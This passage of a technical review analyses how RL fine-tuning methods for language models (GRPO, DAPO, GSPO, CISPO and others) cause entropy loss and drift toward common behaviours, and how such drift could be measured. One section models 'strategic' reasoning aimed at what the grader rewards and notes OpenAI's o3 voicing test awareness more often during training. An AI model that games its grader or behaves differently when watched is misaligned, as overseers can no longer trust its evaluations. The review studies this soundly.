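
Rounding errors can also reduce entropy. Petrenko and colleagues show that storing log-probabilities in a common 16-bit format makes token ratios appear too large on average, so upper clipping occurs too often and lower clipping too rarely. With higher numerical precision, DAPO's entropy rose on a task where it had previously collapsed. Some of the entropy loss in token-level methods may therefore come from rounding rather than the clipping rule.

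### Softer limits and smaller units

Several methods try to combine GSPO's stability with finer control over individual tokens. The method of Glazyrina and colleagues replaces hard clipping with gradual weights and combines the tokens of a response through a geometric mean. In its main version, a token's gradient has the weight

$$w(\rho)=\frac{1}{1+(\log\rho/\tau)^2},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is larger for negative advantages. They say this makes the gradients of penalised tokens fade faster, but in their formula a larger temperature makes them fade more slowly. With one pair of temperatures they tried, 0.2 for positive and 0.3 for negative advantages, a token at a ratio of 1.25 has a weight of 0.45 when rewarded and 0.64 when penalised.

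Under random rewards, this method pushes a token's probability down on average, whether it has risen or fallen, about a sixth as strongly as GRPO's hard clipping does. The push is strongest at ratios of about 1.28 and 0.78, and weaker for smaller or larger moves. Common tokens seldom move that far, so the push should fall mostly on rare ones. The method could therefore bring back some of the preference for common tokens that GSPO removes. The other pair of temperatures, 0.5 and 0.6, makes the push about four times weaker. On three mathematics benchmarks, the main version raised average accuracy over the untrained model by 11.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the Gumbel version, which ignores the sign, and 4.7 for GRPO.

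*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) divides each response into segments at points where the model is uncertain and clips each segment separately. In small runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, its average accuracy on AIME 2025 was 2.5 points higher than GSPO's. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) clips the token and response ratios within separate limits, then mixes them. Both methods still discard gradients according to the advantage's sign, so neither meets the criterion.

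A response-level rule could meet this requirement by discarding every response whose ratio is outside the limits, whether rewarded or penalised. *Stale but Stable* describes such a rule, called SeqClip, but reports no run that uses it alone. Yao and colleagues tested the token-level equivalent and found that training progressed quickly at first but tended to collapse later. Training became more stable when they restored the gradients that pull a token back once its ratio is far outside the limits. Those gradients depend on the sign of the advantage, so restoring them also brought back a possible source of drift.

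## What drift is left when no update is clipped?

If every update uses fresh rollouts from the current policy, every importance ratio is 1 and no update is clipped. DAPO's asymmetric limits, CISPO's cap and GSPO's response-level ratio then have no effect, and the methods differ only in how they weight long responses and whether they divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average update is zero if rewards are random, but if they are informative, the probabilities of two behaviours that earn the same reward can still drift apart.

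### Why the commoner of two correct answers gains

The simplest model has one prompt and a handful of possible responses, each with its own logit $z_a$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_a=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$, and the expected reward is $J=\sum_a p_aR_a$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a}=p_a\,(R_a-J).$$

The factor $p_a$ appears because the model samples response $a$ in a fraction $p_a$ of its rollouts, and each of those rollouts pushes the logit by the same amount.

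Suppose the model answers by algebra 60% of the time and by enumerating cases 10% of the time, both correctly, and guesses wrongly the other 30%. The mean reward $J$ is 0.7. The logit of algebra rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, that of enumeration rises at 0.03, and that of guessing falls at 0.21. The gap between the two correct methods grows at 0.15, although the checker rewards them equally. In general, the gap between two correct methods with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ grows at $(p_1-p_2)(1-J)$.

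The probability of enumeration falls from the start, even though enumeration receives the full reward. Its logit rises, but algebra's logit rises so much faster that enumeration loses about 0.2 percentage points of probability per unit of training.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive the same effect for GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* and check it in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where they could observe the whole distribution. Probability concentrated on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all the correct outputs started equally likely, probability still concentrated on one of them, but which one was arbitrary. The second result reflects chance rather than drift, since an average over many runs would favour none of them.

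The table shows how the example above changes over very small steps. The last two columns show what the results would be if the two correct methods kept their original ratio of six to one.

| Success rate | Algebra | Enumeration | Algebra at a fixed ratio | Enumeration at a fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (start) | 60.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7% | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 2.9% | 84.9% | 14.1% |
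| 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 85.6% | 14.3% |

The drift slows as errors become rarer, because $1-J$ shrinks, but it never reverses. When the model is right 99% of the time, the ratio has risen from 6:1 to 33:1.

Dynamic sampling and dividing by the standard deviation only rescale the update, so they change how fast the model moves along this path but not the path itself. In this model, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO would all reach 99% with the same 33:1 ratio.

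### The result depends on how the policy is updated

Under natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step to its effect on the probabilities, each logit moves on average in proportion to $R_a-J$. Chen and colleagues use this variant in their analysis of GRPO. Their update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of an estimated advantage and then renormalises. The estimate divides by the response's probability, which cancels the factor $p_a$. In the example, the logits of both correct methods rise at 0.3 and the logit of guessing falls at 0.7. The ratio between the correct methods stays at six to one, and enumeration gains probability from the start, as in the last column of the table.

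Frequent sampling alone therefore does not explain the drift. Under both updates, the common method appears in more rollouts and gains more probability in absolute terms. It gains *relative* to the rarer method only when the number of samples determines how far the update moves the logit.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two biases in training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Under reinforcement bias, a correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had. The probability of every correct response therefore grows by the same factor, and their relative frequencies stay fixed. Selection bias can change these frequencies, because rare correct responses are more likely to be missing from the sampled data, and in the paper's model a missing response gets an estimated reward of zero, as if it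 were wrong.

A language model trained with AdamW follows neither update exactly. AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient. All responses also share the same parameters, so reinforcing one can raise or lower the probability of another. The softmax calculation suggests drift toward the more common behaviour, but the size of the effect in a real network has to be measured.

### Errors that come after the choice

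In the example, wrong guesses compete directly with both correct methods, but a model often picks its method first and makes its mistakes later. Suppose algebra and enumeration are the only options at the point of choice, and each leads to a correct answer 70% of the time. Both then have an expected reward equal to the mean, so $R_a-J$ is zero for each and the average update doesn't change the probability of choosing either.

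The later steps can still upset this balance, because the model improves at a method only through rollouts that use it. Suppose it picks algebra 80% of the time and enumeration 20%, and each succeeds half the time. If separate parameters control the two success rates, the log-odds of success initially rise at a rate of 0.2 for algebra and 0.05 for enumeration. Algebra soon succeeds more often, and the reward then favours choosing it.

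This process starts when the two methods receive equal rewards and ends as ordinary learning. Someone who compared them only at the end of training would see that algebra receives a higher reward and wrongly conclude that it had been better from the start.

### Rare behaviours in small groups

A behaviour that occurs 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of 8, 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64. Lochab and colleagues argue that once a correct solution is much rarer than one in $G$, where $G$ is the group size, it gets practically no gradient, keeps losing probability and cannot recover.

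A behaviour missing from a group's rollouts does not always lose probability. The group's advantages sum to zero, so the update leaves the missing behaviour's logit unchanged, and its probability depends on how the other logits move. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 60%, a common correct answer 39% and a rare correct answer 1%. If a group contains ten wrong answers and six common correct ones, the update takes probability from the wrong answer, and some of it goes to the rare answer even though no rollout contained it. The loss that Lochab and colleagues describe occurs when the reinforced answers are already the most probable, which is typical of prompts that the model usually solves.

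The second problem is that the threshold applies to one prompt at a time. That is the right way to count a specific proof of a theorem, but a general habit, such as checking the answer twice or thinking about the grader, can appear on any prompt. With 64 prompts and 16 rollouts each, a habit that appears in 1% of rollouts shows up about ten times per sampling phase, which is enough to reinforce or weaken it.

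Small groups also change only the overall size of the average update. They make the signal for rare behaviours intermittent, with long gaps between strong updates. In a single run, a rare correct method can therefore disappear or become common by chance.

### Random rewards and entropy

With random rewards and no clipping, the average update is zero, but entropy can still change because it is a curved function of the logits. Chen and colleagues calculate this second-order effect for one-token responses under the natural gradient. With two options, of which the commoner has probability $\beta$, the expected change is approximately

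$$\mathbb E[\Delta\mathcal H]\approx-\eta^2\,\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\,\Phi,\qquad \Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

$\Phi$ changes sign at $\beta=0.824$, the threshold mentioned earlier: entropy falls on average below it and rises above it.

The threshold comes from the bell shape of entropy when plotted against the log-odds of the two options. Near the top, the curve bends downward, so equal steps to the left and right lower the average entropy. On the flanks, it bends upward, so the same steps raise the average. The curve switches from one to the other at a probability of 0.824. The table shows the effect of a coin flip that moves the log-odds up or down by 0.5.

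| Starting probability | After a step up or down | Average probability | Entropy before | Average entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79.4% or 58.6% | 69.0% | 0.611 | 0.594 |
| 90% | 93.7% or 84.5% | 89.1% | 0.325 | 0.333 |

In both rows the common option loses about one percentage point on average, but entropy falls in one row and rises in the other. So under random rewards, entropy can fall even when the policy shifts slightly away from the common behaviour.

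Chen and colleagues ran ten simulations from a fairly balanced start and ten from a lopsided one, and entropy grew only from the lopsided start. Their general formula implies that, for a real vocabulary, entropy rises if the average of $-\log\pi$ over all tokens exceeds the entropy by more than about 1. At nearly every position in a text, almost all of the 100,000 or more tokens are extremely improbable, so this condition should hold almost everywhere. This fits the rising entropy in their unclipped runs. But the formula may exaggerate the rise because it uses the natural gradient, which enlarges the steps of rare tokens, unlike ordinary optimisers.

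### Do rare correct answers get neglected in practice?

The most direct evidence comes from *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025), which trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Training used 9,600 theorems, 32 attempts at each, and one optimisation step per batch, so clipping should have played no part. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly raised the share solved within 1 to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original.

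They then ranked the correct proofs of each of the first 800 training theorems by their probability under the original model, and checked which proofs were more probable after training. GRPO often raised the probability of the top-ranked proofs but almost never raised that of the lowest-ranked ones. The same pattern appeared in a toy problem with 128 actions and a two-layer network, so it doesn't require a language model.

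He et al. point out that nothing in GRPO's objective favours probable proofs, and they suspect that the optimiser causes the bias towards them. The softmax calculation suggests a more specific explanation. When responses have equal advantages, each response's logit moves in proportion to how often the model samples it.

The measure applies to exact texts, though, so a low-ranked proof may be a long or oddly worded version of the usual argument. The result is good evidence that training concentrates the model on particular texts, but weaker evidence that one proof strategy displaced another.

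To fix this, they reduced the reward for correct proofs according to probability rank, by about 25% for the most probable proof in a group and hardly at all for the least probable. Wrong proofs still earned zero. They also tried making two or three passes over each batch. The table shows how many training theorems each version solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Version | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
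|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO, one pass | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes | 8,006 |
| Rank-adjusted reward, one pass | 8,023 |
| Rank-adjusted reward, two passes | 8,065 |

The last four versions also had a Kullback–Leibler penalty five times as strong. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but barely improved on the untrained model, so it probably explains little of the gain. With the rank-adjusted reward and two passes, training was more likely to reinforce rare correct proofs than common ones.

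The benefit of extra passes is surprising, because they bring clipping back. He et al. explain that the first pass pushes the probable proofs past the upper limit, so later passes mainly update the rare ones, which are still inside it. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, clipping can protect rare correct answers when rewards are true, even though it tends to work against rare tokens when rewards are random. The extra passes reinforced everything more strongly, including the rare proofs, but the bias toward probable proofs remained in these runs.

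### Entropy in ordinary training

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy drops sharply early in training without intervention. They report a 73% fall in the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the run, across eleven models from four families. This happened with both GRPO and REINFORCE, which in its plain form has no clipping. In their runs, the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive, and a positive covariance lowers entropy.

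A fall in entropy reflects both ordinary learning and drift. In the example with algebra and enumeration, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.19 by the time the model is right 99% of the time. If the two correct methods had kept their ratio, it would still have fallen to 0.46. So about 60% of the fall comes from eliminating wrong answers, and the rest comes from a shift toward one of the correct methods.

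Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov method restricts updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance by penalising changes in their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in an open-source training library, KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% with GRPO to 52.2% for a 32B model, and from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model. Entropy stayed at more than ten times the level where GRPO's plateaued.

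Higher entropy does not necessarily mean more variety among correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues measured what share of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.174 for KL-Cov and 0.154 for GRPO with a general entropy bonus. However, KL-Cov solved more problems than GRPO within 64 attempts on two of the three models.

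### Probability squeezing

Penalties might also concentrate the policy. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an update penalises an improbable response, most of the probability it removes goes to the response that already dominates. The paper calls this squeezing and regards it as a deeper cause of entropy collapse.

Penalising a single sample can shift the policy towards the common token, but these shifts cancel on average. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the solution fails whichever token is sampled. If the model samples the rare token and the update penalises it with strength $c$, the log-odds in favour of the common token rise by $1.8c$. The model samples the common token nine times as often, and each time the penalty lowers those log-odds by $0.2c$. The average rise, $0.1\times1.8c$, and the average fall, $0.9\times0.2c$, are both $0.18c$,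 so they cancel exactly.

On-policy squeezing is therefore noise to first order and cannot by itself produce systematic drift. Squeezing could cause such drift if the penalised samples contained more rare tokens than the current policy would produce, for example when the rollouts are out of date.

Huo and colleagues' experiments do not settle this. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily with more training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. Squeezing would explain this result, but so would the advantage of common correct answers or a lack of useful prompts.

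Their remedy alternates reinforcement learning with phases in which the model learns to imitate a sample of its own rollouts. The sample favors improbable rollouts and includes wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised pass@128 on the competition benchmark BRUMO to 63.3%, 10 points above GRPO.

### What should the ratio between correct answers be?

The remedies counteract concentration, but most replace it with another bias. Under random rewards, the rank-adjusted reward of He and colleagues would still be higher for improbable texts, so the model would drift toward them.

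Gai and colleagues subtract a multiple $\gamma$ of the log-probability from the reward of correct responses only. If the objective also includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight and not a probability, the ideal policy raises the original ratio between the probabilities of two correct responses to the power $1-\gamma/\beta$. If $\gamma$ is half of $\beta$, a ratio of 6:1 becomes 2.4:1. They restrict the change to correct responses because rewarding improbable responses whether or not they were correct helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, but lowered accuracy on MATH-500.

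Lochab and colleagues designed UCPO to make correct rollouts equally probable. It redistributes the total advantage of a group's correct rollouts so that improbable ones get more of it, and a parameter $\tau$ controls the strength of this redistribution. Average pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO on three models, while single-attempt accuracy fell by 2 points on the smallest and hardly changed on the other two. The diversity measure rose from 0.182 to 0.215.

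They prove that equal probabilities are the only optimum of their objective. But by the softmax calculation, the version that redistributes GRPO's advantages should slow the drift without reversing it. When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the gap between two correct ones still grows, at $1-\tau$ times its former rate. When all answers are correct, the advantages are zero, so there is nothing to redistribute.

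If training is meant to leave unrewarded differences alone, the natural target is the original ratio between the probabilities of correct responses, rather than equal probabilities. Lochab and colleagues describe a method called LAD that aims to preserve the previous policy's proportions among correct responses. In the simple softmax model, the natural gradient also preserves these proportions.

### When an on-policy run is not quite on-policy

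Training systems commonly use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute gradients. For example, Huo and colleagues generate with vLLM and train with SWIFT. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they may use different numerical precision or add numbers in a different order. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert.

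The sampler and the training program can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Whether this causes drift depends on which probabilities the importance ratio uses. If the training program computes both the old and the new probability, every ratio is 1 at the first update and nothing is clipped. Under random rewards, the average update is then zero despite the mismatch, because the advantages average zero for any fixed text. With real rewards, the mismatch can add a small bias because the text is sampled with different probabilities from those used in the gradient.

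If the old probability comes from the sampler, clipping can act at the first update. Suppose the trainer's log-odds for a token are 0.25 higher than the sampler's. The ratio is then about 1.28 for a token at 1%, which is beyond an upper limit of 1.2, but only 1.02 for a token at 90%. Rare tokens would again cross the limits first, and the drift that clipping causes could return in a run that its designers regard as on-policy. Logging the ratios and counting the tokens that cross a limit would show whether such a run can serve as an unclipped control.

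### Honest and strategic reasoning

Suppose a model solves its training problems honestly in 60% of rollouts, solves them strategically, by reasoning about what the grader will reward, in 10%, and fails in the other 30%. If both kinds of reasoning earn the full reward, the numbers are the same as for algebra and enumeration, and strategic reasoning would shrink to about 3% of rollouts by the time the model is right 99% of the time. If the two starting rates were swapped, honest reasoning would shrink instead.

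In this model, the head start can outweigh a difference in reward. At 60% and 10%, strategic reasoning that always succeeded would only keep pace with honest reasoning that succeeded half the time. If honest reasoning succeeded 60% of the time, strategic reasoning would lose ground even though it earned much more reward.

These figures are inferred from a model with one prompt and independent logits. Both kinds of reasoning can also fail after being chosen. The drift would then have to come from one kind getting more practice than the other, and could be slower. A natural-gradient update would keep the two kinds in the same proportion. The figures hold only if both kinds earn the same reward. If reasoning about the grader helps on hard problems where honest work rarely succeeds, ordinary learning could make it spread from a low starting point.

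Something like this may have happened in OpenAI's o3, which voiced awareness of being tested far more often as its capabilities training went on. This drift would tend to make a rare behaviour rarer, so the rise suggests that the behaviour had some advantage in reward, or that learning on other prompts carried over to the tests. The drift may still have been present and slowed the rise.

The code-writing habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose and then declined under true rewards, which also shows that a behaviour that starts out more common may not stay so when rewards differ. When honest and strategic reasoning are equally rewarded, the softmax model suggests that their mix at the start of reinforcement learning strongly affects the outcome. Methods that favour rare correct answers would then carry their own risk, because a rule based only on correctness and probability would protect rare strategic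 reasoning as much as a rare proof.

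## What do comparisons of the methods show, and how can drift be measured?

Most comparisons of these methods report accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The best known is the ablation in *DAPO*, which first trains Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and then adds the paper's changes one after another. Each result is the average accuracy over 32 attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
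|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% | |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% | 6 |
| + clip-higher | 38% | 2 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% | 3 |
| + averaging over tokens | 42% | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 8 |

The two changes that deal with overlong answers account for 9 of the 20 points, while clip-higher and averaging over tokens together account for 3. Each gain depends on the changes already in place, so the table does not show how much clip-higher would add on its own.

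The smaller gains could be noise. With 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, the standard error is at most 1.6 points for one row and at most 2.3 points for the difference between two rows. Variation between training seeds adds more noise. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs that differed only in their seeds scored 24.2%, 24.6% and 26.5% on AIME 2024, although their averages over six benchmarks differed by at most 0.7 points. The ablation is therefore good evidence for the whole recipe, but weak evidence for clip-higher or token averaging.

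*DAPO* also reports that the model hardly ever checked or reconsidered its earlier steps at first, but began to do so as training went on. The paper illustrates this shift toward a rare behaviour with examples instead of counts. Ordinary learning could explain the shift, since the reward was real.

### Several methods in one setup

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested individual changes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both base models and "aligned" ones, which had received further training after pretraining. The training sets held 5,000 problems each, at three levels of difficulty. They measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

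| Change | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Aligned models | Base models, where accuracy fell |
| Averaging over tokens | 8B base model | Aligned 8B model, where GRPO's averaging usually did better |
| No division by the standard deviation | Easy training problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens |

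The test of the standard deviation computed it over the whole batch, so it is not an exact test of Dr. GRPO's change. The best upper clipping limit depended on model size. It was 0.32, the highest value tested, for the aligned 4B model and 0.28 for the 8B one.

Clipping affected only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens, which may explain why clip-higher did little for them. The stated batch size equals the number of rollouts per sampling phase, so each phase apparently had a single update, and clipping could affect only slightly outdated rollouts. DAPO made 16 updates per phase, which makes the upper limit apply far more often. The negative result for base models may not carry over to training with that many updates per phase.

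Liu, Liu and colleagues also listed the tokens that were clipped most often. These included "therefore", "if" and "but" when the upper limit was 0.2, but were mostly common words such as "is" and "the" when it was 0.28. This suggests that clip-higher reduces clipping of some of the words at which reasoning changes direction. A simple combination of token averaging and a batch-wide standard deviation outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. However, the published configuration lists only one seed, and the authors warn that other model families may behave differently.

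*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an arithmetic game and tested it on other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.4% to 50.3% with PPO, 50.8% with GRPO and 53.3% with DAPO without dynamic sampling. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the three methods ended within 0.1 points of each other. In the same paper, raising the output limit during evaluation from 2,500 to 16,000 tokens increased another small model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.2% to 73.4%, a much larger change than any difference between the algorithms.

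The largest comparison is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics with an 8B model. They fitted each run's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems to the curve

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the run has made half its gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. This separates methods that learn faster from methods that end higher.

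GSPO and CISPO both had a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO's clipped objective, with CISPO slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or by neither made little difference. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch between the program that generates responses and the one that trains the model, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

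GSPO and CISPO had nearly the same accuracy, even though they differ in a way that matters for drift under random rewards: GSPO discards gradients according to the advantage's sign, and CISPO does not. Results on programming tasks in *CorrGRPO* (2026) are similarly close, with CISPO averaging 50.3% over four benchmarks and DAPO 50.7%.

### Wrong labels are different from random rewards

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared several corrections to GRPO when half the training labels were wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the variants Dr. GRPO, DAPO and SAPO did about as well as plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3% lower on MATH-500 than GRPO trained with clean labels.

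They also rechecked the "incorrect" labels from Shao and colleagues' experiment and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed the correct ones, training only on wrong labels gave results on MATH-500 that were 9% below those from clean labels and similar to those from rewarding format alone. This weakens the earlier finding about wrong labels but doesn't affect the coin-flip result, since coin flips use no labels.

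Training on wrong labels does not test for reward-independent drift, because the reward still depends on the model's response. These wrong labels came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers, so the reward favoured mistakes that the model already tended to make. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as labels, which pushed accuracy below that of the untrained model, but a response still earned a reward only if its answer matched the number.

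### Where training changes the model

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model's next-token probabilities with those of its trained version, at every position in the trained model's answers. They did this to find which of the model's choices had changed, which benchmark scores do not show. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and 0.69 when they have no tokens in common.

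For Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at over 83% of positions after DAPO and over 98% after SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe. The recipes differ in more than clipping, so the paper also compares two DAPO versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An upper clipping limit of 0.2 changed fewer positions than a limit of 0.28 but changed the most affected positions more. In both cases, the average divergence was highest near the start of an answer, where a model often settles on an approach.

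A swapping experiment tested whether these few positions matter. The base model generated the answers, but the trained model supplied the token wherever their predictions differed strongly. The reverse experiment inserted the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers.

| Trained model, on AIME 2024 | Tokens changed in base model's answers | Effect on accuracy | Tokens changed in trained model's answers | Effect on accuracy |
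|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% to over 25% | 29 (5%) | 26% to about 8% |
| DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% to about 8% |

A small share of tokens therefore accounts for nearly all the gain.

At positions with a divergence above 0.1, over 80% of the tokens that the DAPO model ranked first had been among the base model's top three, and only about 5% had a base probability below 1%. Training thus mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible, though clip-higher let it promote more of the improbable ones. But only about 30% of these top-ranked tokens had been the base model's first choice, so at most of these positions training had replaced the base model's most likely token, which a simple pull toward that token would not do.

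The way positions were selected makes that comparison less decisive. If a two-way choice moves from 65/35 to 95/5, the divergence is only about 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1, though the main analysis first drops very unlikely tokens, which can change this figure. A strong shift toward a common option could therefore go uncounted, while reversals are easier to detect. All the trained models in the analysis also learned from real rewards or example answers. Repeating the analysis on models trained with random rewards would show whether drift affects the same positions.

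### A test with coin-flip rewards

None of these studies measures how often a specific behaviour occurs under an uninformative reward. Accuracy and pass@k count correct answers regardless of the solution method, and entropy and divergence do not show which solution method became more common. When the reward comes from a real checker, ordinary learning can also change all of these measures.

A direct test of drift starts with a behaviour that a program can count, such as writing Python code. The researcher should choose the behaviour before training, because searching through many behaviours afterwards will usually turn up one whose frequency changed by chance. A starting frequency between about 20% and 80% leaves room for it to rise or fall.

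It also helps to repeat the test with the behaviour initially in the minority, for instance by using a prompt that lowers starting code use from 65% to 35%. If the algorithm favours whatever is common, code use should rise from 65% and fall from 35%. A rise in both runs would suggest that something else about code matters, such as its length.

Each run then changes one component of the same GRPO baseline.

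| Run | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None: both limits at 0.2, eight updates per sampling phase |
| No clipping | Delete the clip function, keep the eight updates |
| Clip-higher | Raise the upper limit to 0.28 |
| CISPO | Cap the ratio and keep every gradient |
| GSPO | Clip whole responses, with GSPO's own limits |
| No standard deviation | Use the reward minus the group average as the advantage |
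| Constant length divisor | Divide every response by the same number |
| Dynamic sampling | Replace silent groups, and use a rarer reward in this run and a matching baseline |

Testing dynamic sampling requires the rarer random reward, because the method only has an effect when all the responses in some groups get the same reward. This almost never happens in a group of 16 if each response has a 1/2 chance of being rewarded, but it happens in about 36% of groups if the chance is 1/16.

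All runs should share the same starting weights, prompts and number of updates. Each rollout should be used for only one update, and each group should stay within one minibatch, because the proof that the unclipped update averages to zero relies on both conditions. The natural baseline is the unclipped run rather than the starting frequency, since AdamW and the nonlinear relation between parameters and probabilities can shift the average even without clipping.

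*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theory of GRPO with unreliable checkers, supplies a useful check on the reward. It summarises a checker by

$$J=1-\delta_{\text{FP}}-\delta_{\text{FN}},$$

where $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A fair coin has $J=0$, and the expected learning signal then vanishes. The same calculation works for a behaviour: subtract the reward rate of rollouts without code from that of rollouts with it. Over 100 sampling phases of 1,024 rollouts, with code in 65% of them, the difference should usually lie within 0.7 points of zero. A larger gap would suggest a fault in the reward program.

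### Sampling error

Suppose a researcher collects one response to each of 500 problems and finds code in 65% of them. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{500}}\approx0.021,$$

or about 2.1 points. A difference between two independent samples of this size has a standard error of about 3 points, since the errors of both samples contribute. If code use rose from 65% to 70%, the change would be only about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

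*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500. With 36 responses, the standard error of a single frequency would be 8 points. Generating 16 responses to each of the 500 problems would reduce it to about half a point, and generation takes little compute compared with training.

### Variation between seeds

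More responses give a more precise measurement of one trained model, but they do not show what another training run would have produced. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the true frequency between runs, $S$ the number of seeds and $n$ the number of responses per run, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Sn}}.$$

The table assumes that runs differ by a standard deviation of 10 points.

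| Seeds | Responses per run | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 2.3 |

Quadrupling the number of seeds halves the standard error, whereas collecting sixteen times as many responses barely reduces it. With five seeds per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 6.5 points. That would be precise enough to detect a rise like the reported one from 65% to 95.6%, but far too imprecise to detect a 5-point effect.

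The spread also grows during training. If every run ended up using code either always or never, and 65% ended at "always", the standard deviation across runs would be 48 percentage points. Researchers should therefore record the frequency throughout training and choose in advance a comparison step that comes before many runs reach either extreme.

Using the same seeds for each method can reduce the error. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with a variant called Cue-GRPO, using three seeds for each. The share of AIME problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was as follows.

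| Seed | GRPO | Cue-GRPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 3.4 |
| 42 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 4.4 |
| 123 | 44.4% | 46.7% | 2.3 |

GRPO's results varied by 4.5 points across seeds, more than any difference between the methods. The average difference of 3.4 points is about 1.5 standard errors if the six runs are treated as independent. Comparing the runs seed by seed raises this to 5.6, because both methods did well on seed 42. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so this is weaker evidence than 5.6 standard errors would normally be. The difference in single-attempt accuracy was less consistent, with GRPO ahead on two seeds and behind on the third.

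Pairing runs by seed will probably help less in long random-reward runs, because the paired runs begin with the same rollouts and coin flips but their outputs soon diverge. Park and colleagues' two-by-two clipping intervention avoided this problem by comparing copies of one model after a single further update.

Testing on many questions cannot replace training with multiple seeds. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) pooled 21,342 answers from two seeds and found a difference between GRPO and a variant with $p=0.00027$. This is strong evidence that the trained models differ, but it doesn't show whether a third seed would give a similar result. The paper sensibly reports the difference for each seed as well. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) treats each seed as one observation, which is a better approach for a drift experiment. It finds an average gain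 of 0.89 points over GRPO across three seeds ($p=0.027$).

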